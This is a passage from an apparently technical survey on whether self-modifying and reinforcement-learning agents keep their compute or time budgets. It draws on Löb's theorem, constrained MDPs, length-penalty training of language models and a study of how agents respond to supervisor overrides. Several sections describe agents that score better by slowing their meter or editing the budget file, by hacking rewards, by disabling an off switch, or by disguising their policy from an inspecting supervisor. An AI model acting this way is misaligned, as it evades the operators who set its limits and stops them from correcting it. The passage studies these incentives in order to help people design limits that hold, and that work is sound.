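The planner could avoid the gamble if it could prove beforehand that the rewrite was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues use as an example, is an agent that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found a difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle, with agents that rely on such proofs. An agent usually can't check each of its successor's future decisions in advance. If the planner could already work out every route that a longer search would find, it wouldn't need the longer search. The agent therefore has to establish in general that whatever its successor proves will be true.

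Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what an agent can prove about its successors. If S is a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove. An agent that reasons in S therefore can't prove in general that S is reliable, or that a successor reasoning in S is reliable. It could prove this of a successor that used a weaker system, but a line of such successors would lose reasoning power with each generation.

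In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reasons in the same system as the machine and reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine then knows that the statement is provable but can't infer that it is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows the result in advance.

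In another of Weaver's cases, the machine has a short proof that some longer proof exists, but writing out the longer one would take an impossible amount of computation. The agent would seem to need a larger budget to confirm what it already knows. Weaver adds a predicate to the system, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can prove that each of its own theorems is assertible. He lets the machine act whenever it has shown that the required statement is assertible, so it no longer has to write out the long proof. The system avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule for getting from "A is assertible" to A.

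This works for an assistant that only thinks. A successor that also acts is harder to approve, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests that one could forbid the successor to act, which for a self-modifying machine might mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A designer could then put the counter in the code that the machine may not rewrite.

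Weaver also constructs an endless chain of agents, each able to justify starting the next. Each agent must meet a slightly stricter standard than the one before it. The system's symbols for the difference have no definite numerical values. He says Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions have a similarly nonstandard flavour, and he doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

Limits on memory and speed don't remove the difficulty. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge and belief common in game theory and computer science. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences,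 and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

Still, the obstacle is a poor reason to expect a cap to survive. It applies equally to successors with and without the counter, since the agent can't prove in general that either reasons soundly. It also hardly affects a program as simple as the route planner. The planner always keeps the shortest route found so far, so it is easy to prove that a longer search can't return a worse route, and the proof doesn't depend on trusting another program's reasoning. Nor does the obstacle stop an agent that is willing to modify itself without proof.

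Hibbard thinks that proof has little advantage here. An agent's conclusions about the world depend on assumed probabilities and on the reliability of its memory, so he considers proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical estimates. Probabilistic reasoning may also avoid the obstacle. Demski credits Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, and sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, so they follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest case, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on its outward behaviour.

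A planner that loses points for computing doesn't meet that condition, because two planners could submit the same routes and get different scores. The simplest case also has the agent choose its entire policy at once, which Demski acknowledges isn't feasible for powerful agents. These results don't cover compute caps, for much the same reason that the theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't.

### Testing a successor

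Most software engineers would test a rewrite instead of proving it correct. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every update that is a real improvement and reject all others. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The result holds even for checks that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time.

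The guarantees hold again if each test has a fixed compute budget and the list of proposals is finite, because the check can then run every test. But they apply only to the score the check can measure. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

The route planner has a more basic problem, which is that its cap also limits its tests. A version without the counter behaves exactly like the present version for the first 20 units, so no test that fits within 20 units can reveal any benefit or harm from removing the counter. The planner would have to extrapolate from its log of shorter runs, or find some way to continue one test over several jobs.

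Removing an internal limit can also be a mistake. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) deals with agents that revise their own way of learning on limited evidence, such as a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. It examines when self-modification preserves a standard guarantee from learning theory, that a learner with enough data will probably make few errors on new cases, whatever the source of the data. The guarantee still holds if and only if there is a fixed bound on the capacity of all the models the agent could end up using, where capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit. An agent that kept moving to more flexible models could therefore fit its existing data better but lose the guarantee on new cases. This result is no reason to keep the planner's counter, which limits search time and does not affect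 a model's flexibility, but it could be a reason to keep a memory limit that also capped the size of a learner's models.

### Taking the machine as fixed

Russell and Subramanian start from the limits of the machine. They separate an agent into an architecture M, which is a fixed interpreter that runs the agent's program one time step at a time, and the program l itself. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

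l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility that program l achieves on machine M in the set of environments E. They illustrate the idea with a computer that plays tournament chess and has eight megabytes of program memory. No program on it can always play the best possible move in time. But the number of programs that fit in the memory is finite, so at least one of them has the highest expected score.

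Whether the route planner's program can be bounded-optimal with a cap depends on whether the counter belongs to the machine M or to the program l. Suppose again that each unit takes one point off the score. If M stops every search at 20 units, a program written to run for 30 also stops at 20, and no rewrite of the program can score more than 55 points, so the planner's program can be bounded-optimal with the cap in place. But if the counter is part of l, M could also run the same program without it and score 57.64, so the version with the counter is not bounded-optimal.

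For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function describes the designer's problem and need not appear in the program. In their simplest case, where the machine faces a known deadline, the best program is the single decision procedure that gives the best results among those that finish in time. The designer reasons about the deadline beforehand, and the program contains neither a representation of it nor a goal by which to judge it, so the program has no basis for trying to change the deadline.

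This is an attractive way to build a limited agent, but it depends on the machine being fixed. The best program is defined relative to M, without comparing M to a faster machine. An agent that can alter its interpreter or rent a second processor has options the definition leaves out.

### Agents that aim for a range

A designer could instead try to build an agent that doesn't gain from doing better. Armstrong describes one in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. It maximizes f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f is a function that rises in some places and falls in others. For example, f might be 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise.

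A satisficer can turn into a maximizer because its target has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the target also has an upper limit, a maximizer may exceed it. Suppose the planner must keep the expected value of its plans between 70 and 80 points. Its current version stops at 20 units and gets 75, which is acceptable. A successor that runs for 40 units and submits its best plan gets 93.75, so the planner would reject it.

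An agent of this kind can still change in other ways. In Armstrong's example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, chance removes one, and the agent must choose between the other two. Before it knows which pair it will face, it can reach an expected value of 5 by planning to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, so no maximizer could have them. If the values are 0, 4 and 11 instead, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in advance, since it can't get into its range if it is left with 0 and 4. A commenter on the post calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it usually to turn into something else very quickly.

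Armstrong also points out that the agent could mix an extreme strategy with a deliberately useless one. The planner could approve a successor that runs for 40 units, submits its excellent plan 80 percent of the time, and otherwise submits a plan worth nothing. The successor's expected value is 0.8 × 93.75 = 75 points, the same as the present version's, but the successor uses twice as much computation.

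## Budgets written into the objective

The target of Armstrong's range-seeking planner covered only the value of its plans, so the planner could approve a successor that used twice as much computation. The operator can include computation in the objective by subtracting points for each unit used. The planner then judges each proposed rewrite partly by how much it would compute.

### Why a cost term survives

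The realistic chess agent of Everitt and colleagues kept its utility function because it judged the future by the function it already had. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* makes the same point with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he expects that he would then kill. The argument applies to the whole function, so if part of it is a penalty for computation, the agent has reason to protect that penalty too.

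Suppose the route planner loses 1.73 points for each unit it uses. It stops at 20 units and scores 75 − 34.7 = 40.3. A successor that loses only 1 point per unit would run for 27.9 units and produce a better plan, worth 85.6 points. But the present planner evaluates the successor using its own penalty of 1.73 per unit, which subtracts 48.4 points and leaves 37.2, so it rejects the successor. A planner with a penalty of 1 rejects the opposite change, because it scores 57.6 as it is and would score a successor with a penalty of 1.73 at 55. A planner with no penalty has no reason to give its successor one, because the successor would then submit worse plans.

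Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, named this pattern, in which a property could take several forms and an AI wants to keep whichever form it has. His main example is the utility function as a whole, and he thinks prior beliefs and decision theories are similar. The size of an objective's penalty on computation also fits the definition.

As a result, the planner won't correct a wrong penalty on its own. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that plays poker badly, which will probably get better as it improves itself, with an AI that wants the wrong thing, which won't come to want the right one. If the operator meant to deduct 1 point per unit, to match the electricity bill, but typed 1.73, the planner could learn everything about electricity prices and still have no reason to change the number.

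In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that such settings don't correct themselves, but thought building a system that defers to human judgement was more promising than working out the right settings beforehand. He argued that people would need the techniques for deference anyway, to get an AI to defer to human values. The planner's objective could then refer to whatever budget the operator has chosen, instead of containing a fixed number.

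Arbital also distinguishes between wanting to keep one's preferences and being able to. An agent with little skill at self-modification may not know which rewrites preserve its objective. A planner that rewrote its search code clumsily could accidentally remove the penalty on resource use, even though it preferred to keep it.

### Price, penalty or deadline

The simplest cost term is a price c on every unit:

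U(n) = V(n) − cn.

The planner stops when the next unit would add less than c points. With c set to 1.73, it stops at 20 units on the standard job, 30 on a job worth 200 points and 10 on a job worth 50, because each doubling of the job's value adds ten units. Many operators would be happy with this way of rationing computation, but an operator who needs the planner to stop at 20 units whatever the job is worth will have to specify the limit another way.

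One option is to leave the first 20 units free and charge k points for each unit after that:

U(n) = V(n) − k · max(0, n − 20).

The penalty holds the planner at 20 units only if k is at least about 1.73, which is the cap's shadow price when nothing else penalizes computation. With k = 1, the planner uses 27.9 units, loses 7.9 points to penalties and nets 77.6, compared with 75 if it stopped at 20. The necessary penalty grows with the value of the job, reaching 3.47 for a job worth 200. A penalty of 10 per unit is enough for jobs worth up to about 577 points.

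The operator might prefer a flat fine for exceeding the budget. On the standard job, the fine must be at least 25 points, the most the planner could gain from unlimited computation. If it is 20 points, the planner gains more than it loses once it passes about 43 units, and it has no reason to stop after that because further units carry no penalty. A per-unit penalty that is too small, by contrast, lets the planner exceed the budget by a few units.

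A deadline puts the limit on time. Let the machine perform s units per minute, and let results count for nothing after 20 minutes:

U(t) = V(st) if t ≤ 20, and 0 if t > 20.

At one unit per minute, the planner completes 20 units and scores 75. On a machine twice as fast, it completes 40 in the same time and scores 93.75. The planner would keep this deadline in every successor and still have good reason to look for faster hardware. Even if it had to stop planning for five minutes to move to the faster machine, it would complete 30 units and score 87.5. If the move took ten minutes, it would break even. The deadline also gives it no reason to switch off afterwards, because computation after the twentieth minute doesn't change the score.

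The table shows how many units the planner would use under each term.

| Term in the objective | Job worth 50 | Job worth 100 | Job worth 200 | Job worth 100, machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 points for every unit | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.73 points for every unit above 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Nothing counts after 20 minutes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

An operator can combine budget terms, for example a deadline and a steep penalty above 20 units. The planner would protect the combination as readily as any single term.

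### The term as written

The planner protects the formula in its objective, which may differ from what the operator meant. Suppose the objective subtracts 1.73 for each unit that the meter records. If the planner could make the meter count only every other unit, it would run for 30 units, have 15 counted and score 61.5, against 40.3 with an accurate meter. It would do this without changing the formula. If the term refers to the computation that actually takes place, a slow meter brings no such gain and only gives the planner wrong information. But such a term is harder to write down, and in the model of Everitt and colleagues the utility function can depend only on the agent's actions and observations. A deadline has the same weakness if it refers to a clock that the planner can reset. The term may also miss computation that another system does for the planner.

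Christiano's suggestion has a similar problem if the objective is to stay within the number in the budget file, because a planner that can edit the file does better by changing 20 to 40. The budget term would have to refer to the number the operator chose, so that editing the file would not help the planner meet its objective.

Uncertainty can also lead an agent over its limit. Suppose the planner restarts after a crash and thinks it equally likely that it has used 10 units or 20. Reading its log takes one unit. Under a penalty of 1.73 per unit above the cap, reading the log is its best choice, with an average score of 73.2. Planning for ten more units without reading the log averages 72.6, and stopping at once averages 62.5. If the planner had already used 20 units, reading the log puts it over budget. If a condition gave zero points for any overrun, the planner would stop immediately, because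 reading the log would average only 36.6. This strict condition prevents the overrun, but half the time it leaves the planner with a 50-point plan and ten unused units.

### Limits that hold only on average

Engineers often write a budget as a limit on expected cost. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Saute RL* (2022) traces to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and each action earns a reward and leads, partly by chance, to the next state. The constrained version adds costs and asks the agent to

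maximize E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ B.

E is an average over all possible runs, so a run can exceed B if other runs stay below it. Suppose the planner has to average 20 units per job, and one job in ten is worth 200 points while the others are worth 100. The best policy uses 19 units on the ordinary jobs and 29 on the valuable ones. If one job in a thousand were worth 10,000 points, the best policy would use about 86 units on that job, and the planner would barely have to economize on the rest.

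Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a lottery player who wants to keep the expected chance of going broke below a limit. If the probability of winning is under one in eleven, the best plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win is too unlikely for this to affect that expected chance much.

A limit on the average also causes problems for successors. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) contains an example, which Chong and colleagues work through in detail, where the best initial plan stops being the best partway through. The agent may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states, in expectation. It has a 50 percent chance of being sent somewhere it will spend 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that pays $10 per step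 and one that pays $20 per step but involves bad states 10 percent of the time. Planning from the start, it has to reject the $20 option, because taking it would bring the expected total to 15 percent. But an agent that applied the same limit from the point of choice onward would take the $20 option, because 10 percent is under the limit.

An agent that builds a successor partway through therefore can't simply copy the limit. Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains the best if the limit is adjusted for what could have happened on the other branch, which in this case means tightening it from 12.5 to 5 percent. If the route planner must average 20 units over two jobs and has used 30 on the first, it has to give its successor a budget of 10. A successor told to "average 20 units per job" and counting from zero would bring the total to 50 instead of 40.

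Haviv's preferred remedy is a limit that holds on every possible run, although no plan could satisfy it in his own example. *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state the agent observes and changes the objective so that the limit applies to each run separately. A successor that inherits the state therefore inherits the remaining budget too. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several methods of this kind. Some permit small violations, partly because limits that must hold at every step can make the planning problem very hard to solve.

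The Lagrange multiplier replaces the cap of 20 with a penalty per unit, but some limits can't be replaced this way. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on whether a single reward function is enough for any problem, explains why. Suppose the version of the planner that works in blocks of ten units must average no more than 25 units per job. Its best policy is to use 20 units on half its jobs and 30 on the other half. With any penalty above 1.25 per unit it never goes past 20, and with any penalty below 1.25 it always goes on to 30 or beyond. At exactly 1.25 the two choices score the same, so the objective doesn't favor the right mix, and the planner could use 30 every time.

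### Training with a charge for length

Developers of language models put similar terms into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. De Sabbata and colleagues subtracted a fixed price per token from the score. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted a model whose users could choose the length of its reasoning, so they added an instruction to each mathematics problem, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", with a number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The score was

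r = [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0] − α · |N − n|,

where N is the requested length, n is the actual length and α is 0.0003. A thousand tokens too many or too few takes off 0.3 points. A correct answer that runs 2,000 tokens over still scores 0.4, which is better than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

For users who want a maximum length, they trained the model further with a different score. A wrong answer gets nothing. A correct one gets

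α(N − n) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1.

A correct answer that uses exactly N tokens scores 0.5, and one that runs slightly over scores slightly less. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this so that a correct answer with a small overrun would beat a wrong answer within the limit. As a correct answer gets longer, its score falls at the same rate below and above N, so crossing the limit brings no extra penalty. In the route planner example, this would be closer to a deduction for every unit used than to a penalty above a cap.

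On mathematics problems, the average answer length from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only with the first score was within about 3 percent of the requested length. Long and short answers partly cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, where they don't cancel, was 18 percent. The error in the average was 21 percent for general reasoning questions and 41 percent for general knowledge questions. A further 500 training steps roughly halved these two figures and cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10 percent, but slightly reduced accuracy when the budget was large.

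Other developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the first score and 100 with the second, for budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) applies a related idea to models that search for information. Its score for a correct answer includes a bonus proportional to the unused search budget. The bonus has more weight on questions the model usually gets right, so training on those questions mostly teaches the model to search less.

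### Eleven rewards for keeping to a budget

A model that answers one question has to control the length of a single text, while an agent that works in many steps has to spread its budget over all of them. In October 2026, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues from Apple and the University of Oxford published *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, which compared eleven ways of scoring such agents. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used two environments. In AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, they limited the number of steps, app calls or tokens. In BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text, they limited the number of turns.

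A separate agent was trained for each environment and each kind of limit, with six different budgets in each case. The prompt gave the total budget, and after every step the agent was told how much was left. In most cases it could overspend during training, but doing so lowered its score. The baselines were the original models without further training and models trained only to complete the task. Both received the same budget information.

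Two of the rewards include a price that adjusts during training. They start from a constrained problem, which is to complete as many tasks as possible while overspending on at most 5 percent of runs at each budget. Each budget b has a multiplier λ_b. After every batch that includes runs at that budget, the training program updates it:

λ_b ← λ_b + β(p_b − 0.05), kept between zero and an upper limit.

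Here p_b is the share of those runs that exceeded the budget, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for exceeding the budget, Λ_b, is six times λ_b because there are six equally likely budgets. For the larger model, if half the runs at a given budget exceed it, the penalty rises by about 0.027 points per update, compared with a reward of 1 point for completing a task.

The reward called Rate uses only this charge. Dual adds a second charge for the size of the overrun. A run that spends C against a budget of b scores

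R if C ≤ b, and R − Λ_b − ½ · min(C/b − 1, 1) if C > b,

where R is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. Lamb and colleagues keep a separate multiplier for each budget because an agent could otherwise break the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones. An average remains, however. Within one budget, the 5 percent is a share of all tasks, so an agent could satisfy it by overspending on every one of the hardest twentieth.

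The next table compares the ten rewards that depend on the budget. The third column gives the score each reward assigns to a task completed at one and a half times the budget, calculated from the reward's formula. The last column gives the average gap between each reward and the best one at the same budget, measured in percentage points of tasks completed within budget.

| Reward | Treatment of spending | Score at 1.5 times the budget | Average gap |
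|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Adjusting charge, plus a charge for size | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |
| Gate | No points for any overrun | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | Steady charge from the first action | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Curved charge above the budget | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | Curved charge that starts below the budget | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | Exponential loss above the budget | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | Minus one point for any overrun | −1 | 6.0 |
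| Rate | Adjusting charge only | 0 to 1 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | Run ends at the budget | none | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | Mild charge for size | 0.75 | 14.0 |

The mildest penalty did worst by a wide margin, which may have been because it was often smaller than the gain from continuing. The harsh Gate-Neg reward generally produced the agents that overspent least often, but they completed fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with Gate, perhaps because they became hesitant as the limit approached. Developers already use some of these rewards in large models. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

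Telling a model its budget did not reliably keep it within that budget. Without further training, the larger model overspent on more than half of its runs across the range of token budgets. With 36 steps, more than any budget used in training, it completed 37 percent of AppWorld tasks within the limit, and the smaller model completed 19 percent. Agents trained only for task completion did better but still often overspent. The better budget-dependent rewards improved both completion within budget and the share of runs that stayed within it. The improvement carried over to step and call budgets outside the training range, to harder AppWorld tasks, and to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks not used in training.

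Agents with step budgets also learned to fit more into each step. With 10 steps, agents trained on Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only for completion made about one. The prompt had advised all the agents to combine calls, so combining them wasn't cheating. But a step budget doesn't limit calls or the tokens an agent uses for thinking, so an operator who sets one to save computation will save less than the number of steps suggests.

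No reward produced agents that kept to every budget in every setting. The adjusting penalty can't guarantee the 5 percent rate, because Lamb and colleagues capped it so that completing a task over budget would never score below failing within budget. Once the penalty reaches that cap, agents can keep overspending more often than intended. The researchers conclude that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff". The exact ranking of the rewards is less certain, since most comparisons rest on a single training run, and repeated runs with Linear-Mag differed by around ten percentage points at intermediate budgets.

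### A trained habit of thrift

These agents kept to their budgets more often after training, but that is weaker evidence of stability than a utility function that penalizes computation would be. The argument about Gandhi's pill concerns an agent that uses its utility function to judge what a successor would do. In reinforcement learning, the training program calculates the score and uses it to adjust the model, which then tends to behave in ways that scored well during training. The model may or may not have acquired a preference for using less computation, and it would need something like that preference to reject a successor that would use more.

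Imagine two route planners that both stopped at 20 units throughout training. The first planner's objective subtracts 1.73 points for every unit used. The second's objective is V(n) alone, and it stops at 20 out of habit. Their training records look the same. Now someone offers each planner a successor that runs for 40 units. The first planner scores the successor at 24.4 points and itself at 40.3, so it refuses. The second scores the successor at 93.75 and itself at 75, so it accepts. Lamb and colleagues measured whether agents stopped without being forced to, but their environments didn't let agents choose a successor or change their budget, so the results can't distinguish between the two kinds of planner.

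Some of the results look more like habit than calculation. An agent maximizing the Gate score would have no reason to stop after going over budget, because every later outcome scores zero. Yet agents trained with Gate generally went over by comparatively little when they overspent. The accuracy of Aggarwal and Welleck's model also fell when the questions changed from mathematics to general knowledge, although a penalty for missing the requested length would apply equally to both.

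Even an agent that had fully adopted one of these scores as its goal might not keep the budget it was given. Lamb and colleagues score spending relative to the budget stated in the prompt. An agent that valued this score and could write its successor's prompt would get a higher score by stating a larger budget, just as the planner would do better by editing its budget file.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, suggest how an agent might abandon a habit. They point out that the usual methods of training language models on human feedback do not aim for reflective stability. An agent on a long task has to notice when its approach is failing, go back to an earlier point in its plan and think again. The better it gets at this, the more likely it is to re-examine priorities it had followed without question, and it may drop some of them. An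 agent with two steps left and an unfinished task could reconsider the step limit just as it reconsiders its code.

Lucassen and colleagues ran early tests of the two ingredients, the tendency to reconsider and unstable preferences, mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one test, the models began solving quadratic equations by factoring, which could not work for the equations chosen, and the researchers recorded when they switched to the quadratic formula. Another test looked for cycles in the models' preferences. Both the tendency to reconsider and the instability of preferences increased with scale and capability. The models are old and none of the tests involved a budget, so the results support the proposed mechanism but don't show that it would overcome a trained habit of using little compute or time.

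## Budgets enforced from outside

The harness stops the route planner at 20 units, although the planner's objective doesn't include a limit. If the planner learns from experience, many of the runs it learns from will have ended this way. How the training program handles those runs determines whether the planner learns to treat the cut-off as a loss or to ignore it.

### Two ways to score a run that ran out of time

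Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target, which is the reward from that step plus the estimated value of the new state. When a time limit ends the run, the target can either still include the new state's estimated value or count it as zero.

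Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give one rule for tasks that include the limit and another for tasks that don't. If the task has a fixed length, nothing after the limit counts, and the target is

y = r at any ending, and r + γ v(s′, k) otherwise.

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, k is the number of steps left, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. The other rule is for limits that only serve training. Developers often cut practice into short episodes so that the agent meets many different situations, although they want it to run indefinitely afterwards. The target is then

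y = r if the task itself has ended, and r + γ v(s′) otherwise,

where "otherwise" includes running out of time.

Suppose a planner that reroutes vans all day earns 5 points at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and the harness stops it after three steps. The fixed-length rule values its position at 13.55 points with three steps left, 9.5 with two and 5 with one. The open-ended rule always values it at 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points, as if the planner would run forever.

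Suppose that some action would add a fourth step. The fixed-length planner would value its starting position at 17.2 points instead of 13.55, so it would give up as much as 3.6 points for the extra step. The open-ended planner plans as if no end were coming, so it expects 50 points with or without the extra step and would give up nothing for it. Both planners have the same objective, which doesn't mention a budget, but only the fixed-length planner treats the cut-off as a loss and would delay it if it could.

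Pardo and colleagues saw the difference in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When the robot was told how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall. Under the open-ended rule, the robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps and then kept hopping for at least a million.

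An operator might reasonably want either kind of behaviour. The fixed-length planner has an incentive to finish a usable plan by unit 20. The open-ended planner might begin a long reorganization at unit 19 and leave the vans with half a plan. It has no incentive to delay the cut-off, but it doesn't prepare for it either.

Hiding the clock from an agent doesn't make it plan as if its time were unlimited. In one test problem, the agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump to another state, which earns one point but then loses one point at every further step. An agent with a clock jumps at the last step, but an agent without one does best by never jumping, because it can't tell which step is the last. It still experiences the endings, but they look like random events whose likelihood depends on its past behavior. Pardo and colleagues found that these seemingly random endings often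 made training less stable as well.

### Leaving cut-off answers out of training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice. They have to cap the length of each answer, so they must decide whether to count an answer as a failure when the model reaches the cap before finishing. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that penalized such answers by default. This can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may mislead the model about whether its reasoning was valid. The alternative, overlong filtering, leaves these answers out of the calculation that adjusts the model. It made training considerably more stable and improved results on competition mathematics.

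*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the technique as a standard component. It defines the filter as a number m for each answer, equal to 1 if the answer contains its end token and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies each answer's contribution by m, so an unfinished answer doesn't push the model towards or away from the reasoning in that answer.

Filtering discards the whole attempt, unlike the open-ended rule, which replaces the missing future with an estimate. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), warn that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias. For example, suppose a model can try a short method that is right 60 percent of the time, or a long one that reaches the cap on half its attempts and is right on 90 percent of the rest. If unfinished attempts count as wrong, the long method succeeds 45 percent of the time. If the program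 discards them, the long method's measured success rate rises to 90 percent, so training can favour it even though it solves fewer problems under the cap.

Results from training runs fit this pattern. In *VL Norm* (2025), overlong filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared on a number puzzle, probably because answers that exceeded the cap carried no penalty. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise reports that models trained with filtering tended to write longer answers when the cap was 20,000 tokens. With a cap of 8,000, filtering helped substantially.

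*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares filtering out unfinished answers with penalizing them over several stages of training. Filtering helped at a cap of 8,000 tokens, where penalizing so many unfinished answers would have added a lot of noise. At 32,000 tokens, the model did better without filtering. When both models could then write up to 64,000 tokens, the one trained without filtering wrote shorter answers and still scored higher, especially on programming problems.

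Training with filtering does not teach a model that reaching the cap is bad. That may remove one reason to resist a cap, but it also removes a reason to finish in time. An operator who wants the model to finish in time needs some penalty for length. *DAPO* offers one that begins shortly before the cap and grows as the answer approaches it, so it is a cost term like those in the previous section.

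### When the harness overrides an action

At 20 units the planner may choose to continue searching, but the harness makes it submit its plan. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what agents learn when the action that takes place can differ from the one they chose. They add one element to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π.

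In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probability that an action a is executed is the probability that the policy chooses it. In a modified-action Markov decision process, an override can change that probability. The planner's policy determines its actions up to 20 units, after which "submit" has probability 1. The override can also depend on the whole policy. For instance, a supervisor might inspect the agent's neural network and let the agent act only if the inspection goes well.

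An agent could respond to overrides in two ways that its supervisor wouldn't want. It could steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Or it could change its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by appearing harmless to whoever inspects it. Whether it learns either behavior depends on what its training algorithm optimizes for.

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. Its target is

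r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the actions available in the next state. The maximum assumes that the agent will take the best of them. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that actually follows. Suppose the best next action is worth 10 points, and half the time a supervisor replaces it with one worth nothing. Q-learning still uses 10 for the next state, while Sarsa's figure averages 5. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states in which the supervisor tends to intervene.

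Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, given enough experience, arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. A variant of Sarsa that they call Virtual Sarsa does the same, because its learning target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action actually taken. Standard Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it gives the agent an incentive to avoid overrides but not to disguise its policy. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and move towards those with the highest total reward, account for every effect of an override and can learn both to avoid overrides and to disguise the policy.

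In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or for real, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the job properly earns nothing in simulation and 2 points for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 point in either case. Before a real job, a supervisor simulates the agent, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job, which subtracts 3 points.

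They also tested the algorithms on two small grids adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the path to a goal crosses a square where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. In the original version, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses one. An interrupted run of 100 steps therefore ends at −100, so a detour of a few steps is well worth taking. In the other grid, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes most later actions random.

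The average scores below follow from the rewards in the main experiment. An honest agent that chose the real job would average 1.8.

| Algorithm | Policy in the main experiment | Average score | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real job, cheats in both places | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real job, cheats in both places | −2.6 | No | Yes |
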